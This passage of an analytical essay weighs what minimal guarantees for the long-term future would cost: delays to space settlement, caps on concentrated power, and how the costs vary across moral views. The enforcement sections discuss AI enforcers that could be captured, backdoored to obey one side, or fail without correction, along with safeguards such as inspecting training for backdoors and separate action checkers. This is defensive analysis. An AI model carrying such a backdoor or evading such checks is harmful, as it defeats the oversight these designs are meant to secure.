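A delay might even add value. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) explains that the result depends on what ends civilisation. If civilisation ends on a fixed date, for instance when the Sun burns out, a year's delay replaces a year at the final level with another year at today's level. But if it ends because people invent a fatal technology, delaying all progress by a year also postpones that invention by a year, so humanity gains a year at today's level and loses nothing later. In either case, delay puts some distant galaxies out of reach because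 space is expanding, but that may never matter if people destroy themselves first.

### Permanent ceilings

Adding an expiry date to a ban can reduce the loss from nearly everything to almost nothing. If a floor banned travel beyond the Milky Way for a million years, people would lose 0.018% of the reachable galaxies. Under the same ban without an expiry date, they would lose all but one part in a billion of the reachable starlight.

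| Permanent limit | Share of reachable starlight that remains |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The Sun's whole output | 10⁻²⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10⁻⁹ |
| Everywhere from which a ship could still return to Earth | about one eighth |

A rule about enforcement could unintentionally limit expansion. Suppose the floor required every settlement to remain answerable to an authority on Earth. Ord calculates that a ship travelling at the speed of light could go 8.2 billion light-years and still come back. Anything that goes further can never return or even send a message home. That distance is half the radius of the reachable universe, so the rule would confine settlements to about an eighth of its volume, or around 2 billion galaxies.

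If the authority needed to stay in contact forever, the limit would be much tighter. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut off all communication between groups of galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together. The Milky Way's group has 55 galaxies. People could move to a larger cluster, such as Virgo, which has around 1,000, but they would still have to give up almost all of the 20 billion galaxies.

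AI enforcers that travel with the settlers and apply the rules locally would avoid this ceiling, but they would have to do so correctly for billions of years with no way to be corrected from home. The choice of enforcement method could therefore foreclose far more future value than the guarantees themselves.

A ceiling is also much safer if later generations can remove it. If drafters aren't sure that settling distant galaxies is wise, a ban that expires after 10,000 years would give people time to think and put only one part in 550,000 of the galaxies out of reach. But whoever enforces the ban might refuse to let it expire. By the straight-line rule, even a one-in-a-million chance of that would add an expected loss equal to about 5,500 years of delay.

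### Rivals who arrive first

These estimates assume that nobody else is competing for the same galaxies. Sandberg finds that if two groups from the same species race to settle the universe, and neither can hide its activities from the other, the group with more resources completely pre-empts the other. Compound growth therefore matters a great deal. After 327 years, an economy growing at 10% a year has about 20 times as much energy as one growing at 9%, which it can use to send faster ships. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram and saves about 9 million years over a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of space.

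If a floor applies to only some groups, those groups could therefore lose nearly everything, even if it slows them very little. The winners would settle the galaxies instead, so the value lost depends on how the winners use them. Still, anyone who expects the winners to ignore the floor has a strong reason to insist that it bind everyone.

Alien civilisations could also settle regions that people leave unsettled. Bostrom notes that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that no one else will settle parts of it first. But this competition only somewhat increases the loss from delay. If aliens expanding at nearly the speed of light would otherwise meet us a billion light-years away in every direction, leaving a year later would move the border about half a light-year closer. The volume we settled would shrink by one part in 670 million, which is eight times the yearly loss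 without rivals but still negligible.

Some evidence suggests that such rivals are rare. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes that left 5 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from 77 million galaxies. Nobody has seen any sign of such probes. That doesn't rule out newer or faster civilisations, because an expansion close to the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from it. Ord adds that a civilisation could hide its approach by delaying any activity that distant astronomers might notice.

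### People who can't wait

Delay looks much worse to someone who cares mainly about people already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this person-affecting view, which gives no weight to bringing new people into existence. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), almost 0.8% of everyone alive. That share is more than 40 million times the share of galaxies that a year's delay would lose.

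Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligent AI could cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400. If launching the AI carried a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it would still increase average life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much extra life people would gain. If AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, it would fall to a third.

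This first calculation allows only two choices, launching immediately or never. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. In this version, the best delay is usually short, from a few months to several years, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In many cases the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they have the system to study.

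In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter who defends the analysis concedes that they wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view overall and treats it as one part of a more complicated ethics. Bostrom's earlier paper argues that safety should nearly always come before speed if all possible future lives count, but that if only existing people count, the risk of a catastrophe has to be weighed against the risk that they will die of old age first.

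It matters a great deal what a minimal floor delays. If negotiating the guarantees held up AGI by a year, about 62 million people would die in the meantime, and better medicine might have saved many of them. But a rule that took effect after AGI arrived and only slowed the settlement of other galaxies wouldn't delay that medicine.

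## What would permanent limits on concentrated power cost in growth?

A cap on power would have to apply as soon as AGI arrives, because one country or company could pull ahead of everyone else within a few years. The cap could therefore slow growth during the lifetimes of people alive today, and also delay the settlement of space. How much it slows growth depends mostly on whether everyone else can keep up with the leader.

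A limit on one actor's share doesn't limit the total. Suppose that nobody may use more than half of the world's energy, and that the leading country uses 40%. If energy use grows by 30% a year everywhere, the total after a century is about 250 billion times as large, the leader still has 40%, and the cap has never constrained anyone. In general, if the cap is a share *c*, and everyone except the leader uses *F* in total, world energy use can be at most

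*F* ÷ (1 − *c*).

A 50% cap on any one actor's share of the world's energy use lets the leader use as much as everyone else combined, and this limit rises whenever their use does. The cap slows growth only if the leader could otherwise grow faster than everyone else combined.

### Can a leader outgrow everyone else?

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and their relative sizes don't change if they all grow at the same steady rate. Davidson considers whether AGI would end this pattern in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI systems and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which raises output again, so growth could keep getting faster. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

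In Davidson's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a larger economy pulls further ahead. If a leader starts with 60% of world output and never trades, its economy will have grown about 200-fold by the time it produces 99%, while the rest of the world's will have tripled.

Trade makes this harder because growth then depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with each other. It would first need to produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is plausible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

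The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which would mean giving up valuable sales abroad. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

In the same model, a world that trades as one economy initially grows two thirds faster than a leader with 60% of that economy would alone. A cap that gave the leader a reason to keep trading and sharing could therefore raise total growth. The model leaves out a likely drawback, which is that a leader may spend less on research if its rivals quickly get the results.

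### A leader that has to wait

The cap reduces growth more if the others can't keep up and the leader has to slow down to match them. Suppose the leader starts with 25% of total energy use and the cap is 50%. If the leader's energy use could grow by 30% a year and everyone else's by only 10%, the leader would reach the cap in less than seven years. Without the cap, it would have 99% of the total after 34 years.

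World energy use would match the Sun's full output after 124 years without the cap and 322 years with it. Each year of delay puts one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable universe out of reach, so the cap's delay of about 200 years would lose about 4 parts in 10⁸, or roughly 700 of 20 billion galaxies.

People alive today have more to lose, because they have only about 40 years left on average, and world energy use would reach 1,000 times today's level after 32 years without the cap but 68 years with it. But much of the early growth would belong to the leader, and other people might see little of it. People alive today would lose less if the leader had to share its technology than if it had to slow down.

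The table shows how the loss changes if the cap does something other than slow the leader to 10%.

| What happens under the cap | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|
| Others keep pace with the leader | none |
| The leader slows from 30% growth a year to 10% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The leader slows from 30% growth a year to 1% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Ships travel 1% slower | 3% |
| Every star yields 5% less, permanently | 5% |
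| Nobody except the leader can grow | almost everything |

In the last row, the cap on the leader's share becomes a cap on the total. If the others stay at their present energy use, a 50% cap limits the world to 1.5 times today's use, and even a 99% cap allows only 75 times. The others are unlikely to all stop growing at once, because countries that fall behind can copy technology, as Japan and China did. But some people might choose not to increase their energy use, for religious or environmental reasons, and a badly written cap could give them a veto over everyone else's growth. The drafters could avoid this by letting a leader that reaches the cap split into independent parts, though someone would have to check that the parts really were independent.

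A cap on energy use wouldn't slow ships much by itself. Armstrong and Sandberg's launch at 80% of light speed needs six hours of the Sun's output, so an actor limited to a tenth of that output would need 60 hours. Rules against racing could do far more damage. Under Forethought's proposal, an AI enforcer on every ship would stop any ship that broke such rules. If the rules included a speed limit that slowed ships by 1%, the loss would be about 800,000 times that from the 200-year delay.

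The 5% in the table only illustrates what would happen if large projects worked permanently better under one owner. Trade already provides many of the benefits of scale without common ownership. For example, no country can make advanced computer chips alone, but countries that trade with each other can. Messages between galaxies take millions of years, so a single owner could hardly run operations in several galaxies as one business.

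### Monitoring and enforcement

Someone has to notice when an actor is about to exceed the cap, and there may be little time. Davidson imagines an AI company with $1 trillion of factories and robots that double every month. In nine months they would be worth more than the $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, but if it happened, an annual inspection would come too late.

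Monitoring space is harder still. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone describes how someone could pass off a huge array of solar collectors as an asteroid mine, or build it on the far side of the Sun. Stone gives this about a 20% chance of working, and then only briefly. But in his model, a rival who noticed after four years would have to invest $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million.

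Beyond the solar system, nobody can enforce a cap from Earth. Someone on Earth who sent a question to the nearest star would wait more than eight years for an answer, and about 5 million years for one from the Andromeda galaxy. Forethought notes that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months. If someone conquered a distant galaxy, its neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years, and they would have little reason to go to war over it.

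That is why Forethought wants the enforcer to travel with the settlers. The enforcer would have to remain stronger than anyone in the colony, watch the colony's industry, possibly including every large factory, and audit its use of computers. Forethought accepts that some people would value such a future less because of the lost privacy and freedom.

The enforcers would also have to be extremely reliable. If there were one at each of 10²² stars, each would need less than a 1 in 10²² chance of ever failing to keep the expected number of failures below one. A cap on power could tolerate more failures than a ban on weapons that might destroy the universe, because a tyrant confined to one star would harm only the people there.

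It would be much worse if someone captured the whole system. If that made the future worthless, even a 1 in 28 million chance of it would reduce expected value as much as the 200-year delay. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first group to build superintelligent AI might be able to disarm every military power and take control of space resources. So the group that most needs a limit on its power may also build the system that enforces it.

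*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes several safeguards for a superintelligent AI that keeps the peace on Earth. The major powers would agree on its duties and inspect its training for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make it obey one side. Separate systems could choose its actions, check that they were within its remit and carry them out. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus.

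This design would itself reduce growth, because the enforcer must block or audit any AI powerful enough to overcome it. Everyone else's AI could advance only as fast as the enforcer's ability to supervise it. Under the proposal, the enforcer would keep improving itself to raise this limit, but the limit would become permanent if the enforcer ever stopped improving.

Using several designs would protect against a shared flaw. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of having a flaw that lets someone take it over. With one design everywhere, there is a 1% chance of losing everything. If ten unrelated designs each guard a tenth of the stars, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to almost 10%, but each flaw exposes only that design's tenth. The expected loss is still 1%, but the chance of losing everything falls to nearly zero.

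This works only if a captured region can't attack the others. Forethought worries that a single rogue region might have weapons that could destroy the rest, in which case having more designs would increase the danger. It would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the enforcers would stick to their narrow duties. It also suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has permanently separated the galaxies, since nobody could then conquer another galaxy.

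### Limiting claims to space

Rules about who may claim space resources could prevent some concentrations of power before enforcement is needed at every star. MacAskill's proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* include banning ownership of certain kinds or amounts of space resources, and requiring multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses them. The rules could be set to take effect once the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there.

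MacAskill expects that without such limits, whoever grabs resources first will probably keep them, and thinks this could waste almost all potential value. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the first allocation of star systems would strongly influence the final one, so later trade might not correct a bad start. Early deals might also be very unfair. *A night-watchman ASI* imagines a 1700 treaty in which England gave the other major powers Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody today would accept that treaty, since the other powers had no idea what they were giving up and couldn't speak for later generations.

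MacAskill also suggests an agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources in the near term, which, unlike a cap on shares, would limit the total. He estimates that industrial growth would level off at about a billionth of the level it would otherwise reach. The loss would be tiny if the agreement soon expired but nearly total if it never did, as with a ban on leaving the Milky Way.

MacAskill therefore wants major new laws and institutions to need renewal after a set period, such as 20 years. The international satellite network Intelsat began this way, under interim agreements that helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But a leader could wait for a cap to expire if it expected to be strong enough by then.

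### What a cap could buy

A cap can protect even the people who are currently ahead. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule that stops any group from outgrowing the rest.

MacAskill gives three reasons to fear a single ruler. People who seize total power are likely to be unusually ruthless. They are also less likely to improve their moral views, because they have no rivals who can argue with them. And if their views are wrong, no one else has resources to trade with them. A commenter on a short overview of Forethought's proposals quotes these reasons and replies that AI might let someone take over through technical foresight more than ruthlessness, that AI-written persuasion could ruin public debate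 however widely power is spread, and that a wise ruler could set up new ways to make moral progress.

For someone who thinks that twice the resources yield twice the value, spreading power doesn't by itself raise expected value. One ruler with a 10% chance of using everything well gives an expected value of 10% of what is possible, and so do ten independent rulers who each control a tenth and have the same chance of success. With ten rulers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, which matters a lot to someone who mainly wants some of the universe to go well. The expected value rises only if the cap leads to better rulers, better moral views or trade between people who value different things, but a relative improvement of 4 parts in 10⁸ would make up for the 200-year delay.

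Competition between many actors can also waste resources. Forethought warns that settlers might burn whole stars' worth of energy to reach new territory first, though it is unsure how large this waste would be. *Against the Empire* (2008) points out that arms races divert resources from a civilisation's real goals. But it argues that expansion under an imperial state would burn shared resources too, so a single ruler would not necessarily prevent the waste. A cap on holdings combined with agreed rules for dividing new territory would reduce the incentive to race, because nobody could keep more than the rules allowed.

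Defence might cause a more lasting loss. Stone guesses that a star system could hold off an attacker of equal size with between 5% and 20% of the energy the attacker used. Stone therefore expects few wars, but thinks that every system would still need constant surveillance and a protective field of debris. If these took 5% of each star's output forever, the loss would be more than a million times that from the 200-year delay. In that case, a shared enforcer that made these defences unnecessary would be worth having only if the share of output it used and its chance of being captured added up to less than 5%.

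## Does losing a small share of resources mean losing a small share of value?

Losing stars matters only because of the value people could have created with them, and moral views differ enormously about how much that is. We compare these views using a floor that reserves one part in 10¹² of the reachable universe for everyone alive when AGI arrives. That is 10 billion stars, or slightly more than one per person. For each view, we need to know how much value this reserve forecloses if the rest of the future goes as well as possible, and how much it secures if the rest has no value.

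In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask which moral views imply that a very good future would be easy to reach. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1, and call a future mostly great if its value is above 0.5 and a eutopia if it is above 0.9. They call a moral view easygoing if many likely futures are mostly great on that view, and fussy if few are. As a rough test, a view is fussy if the probability of a mostly great future is below 1%, given that humanity survives and nobody tries harder than today to bring about the best outcomes.

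### Linear views

On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, yield twice the value. The standard example is total utilitarianism, on which the value of a future is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. The reserve then forecloses at most one part in 10¹² of the value of the best feasible future, about as much as leaving for other galaxies two days later would. The loss is smaller if the people who hold the reserve use some of it well.

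It also secures at most one part in 10¹². Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia, in which 100 billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or artificial minds. This society stays around one star, so on a linear view it has at most 10⁻²² of the achievable value. The true figure may be far lower. If one star can support 10²⁵ lives at a time, as Arbital estimates, 100 billion people are one part in 10³⁶ of the lives that all reachable stars could support.

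On a linear view, the reserve raises expected value if the living would use those stars better than whoever would otherwise get them, and lowers it if they would use them worse. As with delays, even a tiny change in the risk of extinction would matter more.

Linear views are fussy because achieving most of the possible value requires using most of the reachable resources in nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses of resources to yield far more value than almost all others, much as a few papers receive most citations. They mention a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the best use of a star is 100 times as good as a typical pleasant one, a universe full of pleasant lives has only 1% of the value of a universe devoted to the best use. The reserve changes this little,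 because it leaves almost all resources available for the best use.

On some views, value grows faster than resources. But even if it grew with their square, the reserve would reduce it by only two parts in 10¹². *No Easy Eutopia* sets these views aside as very implausible, partly because they would justify accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster.

### Views with an upper limit

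Suppose humanity could have either common-sense utopia for certain, or a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. In their summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that intuition strongly favours the certain utopia, but argue that it is mistaken. Anyone who sides with intuition must give common-sense utopia a value above 0.1, which is impossible on a linear view.

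A bounded view allows it, because value approaches an upper limit as resources increase. One simple curve is

value = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*),

where *n* is the number of stars people use well and *k* is the number it takes to get halfway to the limit. If *k* is a quarter of a star, one star yields 0.8, which is the value Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia in an example of a bounded view. The table shows what happens at higher limits, with values again measured against the best feasible future. The cost column assumes that the living waste the reserve, and the last column assumes that they use it well.

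| Stars needed to get halfway to the limit | Cost of the reserve | What the reserve secures alone |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a star | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵ | almost 1 |
| 10 billion | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10²² | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

If each extra star adds no more value than the one before, setting aside a small share of the stars as a reserve loses at most that share of the value. The reserve, used well on its own, secures at least the same share. If value has a low limit, the reserve sacrifices practically nothing and could secure almost all the value, although stars alone don't guarantee the freedom and peace of common-sense utopia.

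### What the limit applies to

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are not nearly this easygoing. They think the most natural limit applies to the value of the whole universe. According to leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the observable part, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity can then add only a little to the total, and over such a small range, value increases almost in proportion to what humanity adds.

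If other civilisations have already contributed a million times as much value as humanity ever could, then on the curve above, the last star humanity used would add about two parts in a million less value than the first. The view is then effectively linear, so the reserve again forecloses one part in 10¹² of future value, and common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing.

This argument depends on what exists elsewhere. If the rest of the universe were empty, a low limit on the universe's total value would also be a low limit on what humanity could add, and common-sense utopia could be worth 0.8 after all. So someone with this view would need to know about life beyond the observable universe to tell whether the reserve secured nearly everything or nearly nothing.

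To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes. But then a plan can count as better even though it gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose the rest of the universe has either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. Plan A adds 5 units in either case, for a total of 5 or 15. Plan B adds 15 units if the rest has 0 and destroys 4 if it has 10, for a total of 15 or 6. Plan B is better for the universe, since an even chance of 6 or 15 beats an even chance of 5 or 15. But if 5 units are close to the limit on humanity's contribution, Plan B's extra gain counts for little and its harm outweighs it, so Plan A counts as better.

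The limit must also be low. If it takes all 10²² stars to get halfway to it, as in the last row of the table, the results are almost the same as on a linear view.

### Counting goods and bads

Even with a low limit on humanity's contribution, much depends on how suffering enters the sum. If *v* is the curve that turns amounts into value, *g* is the amount of good and *b* is the amount of bad, there are two ways to combine them:

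- Joint counting subtracts the bad from the good before applying the curve, which gives *v*(*g* − *b*).
- Separate counting applies the curve to each and then adds the results, which gives *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*).

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose value is limited to between −1 and 1, and 1 unit of good or bad gets halfway to the limit. Counting good and bad jointly, as a net 9 units, makes the mixed future worth 0.90 and the pure one 0.83. Counting them separately makes the mixed future worth only 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, while the pure one is still worth 0.83.

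Separate counting seems more natural to them, but it makes tiny amounts of suffering extremely important. In their main example, a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable stars and puts one star's worth of its resources, or one part in 10²², to bad use. If common-sense utopia around one star is worth more than 0.5, and bads count as heavily as goods, then that one star subtracts more than 0.5. This leaves the future worth less than half of what was achievable, however good the other stars are. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the future is worth at most 0.2. One part in 10²² of today's global wealth, which is about $400 trillion, would be 4 millionths of a cent.

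On this view, a floor that takes up a trillionth of the resources could destroy most of the value. The reserve gives each living person 1.25 stars. If one person filled their share with suffering as intense as the happiness in common-sense utopia, the value of an otherwise perfect future would fall from 1 to about 0.17. A guarantee that let people do whatever they liked with their share would therefore be very dangerous, and a ban on creating minds built to suffer would be worth far more than any guarantee of resources.

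How much such a ban achieves depends on whether badness also has a limit. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a million stars' worth of suffering, and the ban prevents 99.99% of it. If badness has the same limit as goodness, the remaining 100 stars' worth still keeps the future's value down to about 0.002, so the ban achieves almost nothing unless it is nearly perfect. If badness has no limit and each star's worth subtracts 0.8, the ban raises the future's value from about −800,000 to −79. In that case prevention is worth giving up almost any amount of resources, because people could give up all but a million stars and lose less than one part in a million of the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there is a meaningful limit on badness. If there were, and the world were already close to it, a little extra happiness would justify adding a vast amount of suffering.

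Under joint counting, a small share of suffering lowers the future's value much less. If 1% of the stars were full of suffering, the other 99% would outweigh them, and the future would still be worth almost 1. Joint counting runs into difficulty when good and bad are closely balanced. If happy galaxies exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of suffering, the future would be no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would then raise the future's value to 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this scale tipping, and they find it implausible that so small a change could matter so much.

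Scale tipping also makes a floor less reliable. The reserve secures nearly all the value if happiness and suffering balance out in the rest of the future, but none if suffering there exceeds happiness by more than 10 billion stars' worth. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, even a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. Extinction might then be better in expectation than survival, and in that case a floor that helped humanity survive would lower expected value.

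In the discussion of the summary, a commenter, OscarD, suggests multiplying people's average wellbeing by a number that levels off as the population grows. One more happy galaxy then changes very little, so scale tipping disappears. MacAskill agrees, and notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed such a view. But MacAskill objects that the limit would still have to apply to humanity's contribution, and that the view would probably favour extinction. The view also offers little support for a small reserve in a crowded universe. If most other minds were miserable, the happiness of people on a trillionth of the stars would hardly change the average.

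### The Saturation View

Another way to limit value is to limit how much near-copies of the same thing can add. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, starts from a problem with most theories of which populations are best. If one kind of life yields the most wellbeing per unit of energy, these theories imply that it would be best to copy that life as many times as possible. MacAskill thinks a world of varied, excellent lives would be better, even if most of them were slightly less happy.

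MacAskill compares the possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together and a light above each point. Each good experience adds current to the light above its own point and to those nearby. The first experiences in a region make it much brighter, but the brightness levels off as more are added. Bad experiences have their own brightness, and a world's value is its total good brightness minus its total bad brightness. By default, he counts experiences rather than whole lives.

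A toy version of the theory has nine cells in a square, and a cell with current c has brightness c/(c + 1). Copies of a single kind of experience can light at most six cells, so a world containing only those copies has a value below 6, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, MacAskill suggests that lighting most of the wheel would take trillions of trillions of different kinds of experience, so any one kind could light only a minute part of it. A second copy of an excellent experience still adds almost as much value as the first, and the value of further copies falls off only once there are a great many.

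On this view, the value of a human reserve depends largely on what everyone else creates. Suppose that each kind of experience adds value separately, with diminishing returns, and that AI minds have created 999 units of each of eight kinds but no human-like experience. Three units of human-like experience would add 0.75 units of value, about 250,000 times as much as the 0.000003 added by three more units of one of the AI kinds. But if other minds had already created huge numbers of human-like experiences, the reserve would add almost nothing.

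The reserve also can't secure a good future on its own. In his replies to readers, MacAskill says that even a future full of joyful and very diverse lives might reach only a small fraction of possible value if those lives were all human-inspired and left out AI and alien forms of life. If human experiences accounted for 1% of the wheel, a future with only those experiences could be worth at most 0.01.

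How close the reserve gets to that maximum depends on when extra copies begin to add less value. For illustration, MacAskill supposes that it might take 10³⁶ replicas to get more than halfway to the limit for one kind. By Arbital's estimate, all reachable stars could support about 10⁵⁵ century-long lives over 10 billion years, or about 10³¹ lives of each kind if there are 10²⁴ kinds. That is far too few for extra copies to lose much value. So if each life counts once, value on this view rises almost in proportion to resources, and the reserve gives up about a trillionth of the value and secures about a trillionth.

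If every second of life counts as a separate experience, there are about 3 × 10⁴⁰ of each kind, and almost the whole wheel is bright. The reserve then forecloses much less than a trillionth of future value. If nobody else created anything of value, the reserve would light the human part of the wheel to about three millionths of full brightness, for a total value of 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 30,000 times its share of resources. The value of a human reserve therefore depends on how finely one divides up experience, which the draft leaves open.

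### Who benefits from variety?

The main objection to the Saturation View, from Elliott Thornley, is that replacing a world of identical best lives with a varied one makes someone's life worse and nobody's better. *The Reified Referent* illustrates this with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one has a foot massage and the other a wonderful meal. In another, both have the meal. Everyone enjoys themselves equally in both worlds, yet on the Saturation View the world with the massage is better.

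MacAskill replies that variety makes the pattern of a whole world better, much as some people think art or wild nature has value apart from anyone's enjoyment of it. He adds that most people would choose a life of many wonderful experiences, many of them less than perfect, over one perfect moment repeated forever. Paolo Lammens, commenting on the draft's summary, suspects this preference comes from our fear of boredom, which the example is supposed to exclude. But *The Reified Referent* concedes that adding up happiness across people, or preferring equality, also involves a pattern that nobody experiences. Thornley's objection is therefore most persuasive to people who already think a change must benefit someone to be an improvement.

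Tobias Häberli, another commenter, finds it hard to accept that a deep and happy life could add almost nothing because enough similar lives exist elsewhere. This is a particular problem for a human reserve, whose value would depend on human experiences being rare. If enough distant aliens lived as we do, the reserve would lose most of its value, although its inhabitants would be just as happy. MacAskill answers that only enormous numbers of very similar experiences have this effect. But he accepts that in an infinite universe every region may already be fully bright. In that case, nothing humanity does could add value unless even infinitely small improvements count.

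MacAskill thinks suffering poses the most serious problem for his view. If the total badness of bad experiences also levels off, new torture adds very little badness once enough similar torture exists, and banning it would achieve little. He could avoid this by letting badness add up without limit, but then preventing a tiny chance of an even worse future could outweigh almost everything else.

### Is eutopia really so hard to reach?

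Moorhouse and MacAskill show that easygoing views have awkward implications, but so do the alternatives. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Some people will find that harder to believe than scale tipping, and they could reasonably keep a low limit and accept its problems. Someone who is unsure could try to average across the views, but the result depends heavily on how they compare value between the views.

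The argument also relies on the scale ranking any two futures against each other, which *No Easy Eutopia* calls "a very substantive assumption". Someone might think that common-sense utopia and a universe of digital minds are wonderful in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. For that person, common-sense utopia has no definite value on the scale, so neither 10⁻²² nor 0.8 is correct. They could still agree that a future with slightly fewer stars is slightly worse than the same future with all of them, so they could judge the loss from the reserve but not what share of the achievable value it secures.

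In a *Better Futures* discussion thread, Moorhouse points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be far better than today's world, and that its joy and freedom "would be entirely real". A floor that secured common-sense utopia would give 100 billion people at a time wonderful lives, even if it added only 10⁻²² on a linear view. *No Easy Eutopia* also separates what people should hope for from what they should do. A gamble on the best future may have a higher expected value than common-sense utopia, but it could still be wrong to risk other people's lives on it.

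A reader in the same thread argues that since humanity will probably miss the very best futures anyway, it should aim for very good ones that are easier to reach and keep. Moorhouse hopes that similar policies, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power, would serve both aims. The reader warns that the aims could conflict, because the nearest very good future may lie in the opposite direction from the best. A narrow target can still be likely to be hit if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares hitting such a target to achieving powered flight. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

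The table shows how much value is lost by setting aside the reserve if the rest of the future is as good as possible, and how much value the reserve secures if nobody else creates anything good. A low limit means that one star's worth of good has a value of 0.8.

| Moral view | What the reserve costs | What the reserve secures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | at most 10⁻¹² | at most 10⁻¹² |
| Limit on the whole universe, with many other civilisations | at most about 10⁻¹² | at most about 10⁻¹² |
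| High limit on humanity's contribution (10²² stars to get halfway) | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Low limit on humanity's contribution, joint counting | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵ | almost 1, or nothing if suffering elsewhere outweighs it |
| Low limit on humanity's contribution, separate counting | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵, or 0.83 if one person fills their share with suffering | almost 1, or at most 0.2 if there is a star's worth of suffering anywhere |
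| Saturation View, if human experiences are 1% of the wheel | at most 10⁻¹² | less than 0.01, and almost nothing if similar experiences are already common elsewhere |

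## Would good futures keep to the floor without being made to?

Most of the costs so far arise when a floor makes people do something they otherwise wouldn't. If people in every good future would honour the guarantees anyway, those costs largely disappear. The argument runs as follows:

1. In every future worth wanting, everyone now alive can live well, nobody has unchecked power, and nobody builds minds to suffer.
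2. A floor that guarantees these things therefore rules out no future worth wanting.
3. The futures it does rule out are bad, so losing them costs nothing.
4. The only remaining cost is enforcement.

This redundancy argument implies that the floor is unnecessary wherever things go well. The argument depends entirely on its opening claim, which is very strong because a single good future that breached the floor would disprove it. But the floor can still be worth having if such futures are rare enough.

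### How rare is rare enough?

Let *b* be the chance of a bad future that the floor would improve, and *r* the value it would rescue there. Let *g* be the chance of a good future that breaches the floor, and *l* the value lost when people have to settle for the next best future. If enforcement costs *e*, the net effect of the floor on expected value is

*b* × *r* − *g* × *l* − *e*,

and the floor breaks even when

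*g* = (*b* × *r* − *e*) ÷ *l*.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that whoever controls the future leaves everyone else with nothing, and that the floor would raise the value of that future from 0 to 0.05, an expected gain of 0.01. Suppose also that the floor's enforcer has a 1% chance of ruining a future that would otherwise be worth 0.1, an expected loss of 0.001. A good future that breaches the floor is worth 0.9 and the best substitute is worth 0.1, so excluding the good future loses 0.8. If *g* is the chance that the floor excludes such a future, the net effect is 0.009 − 0.8*g*, and the floor raises expected value as long as *g* is below about 1.1%.

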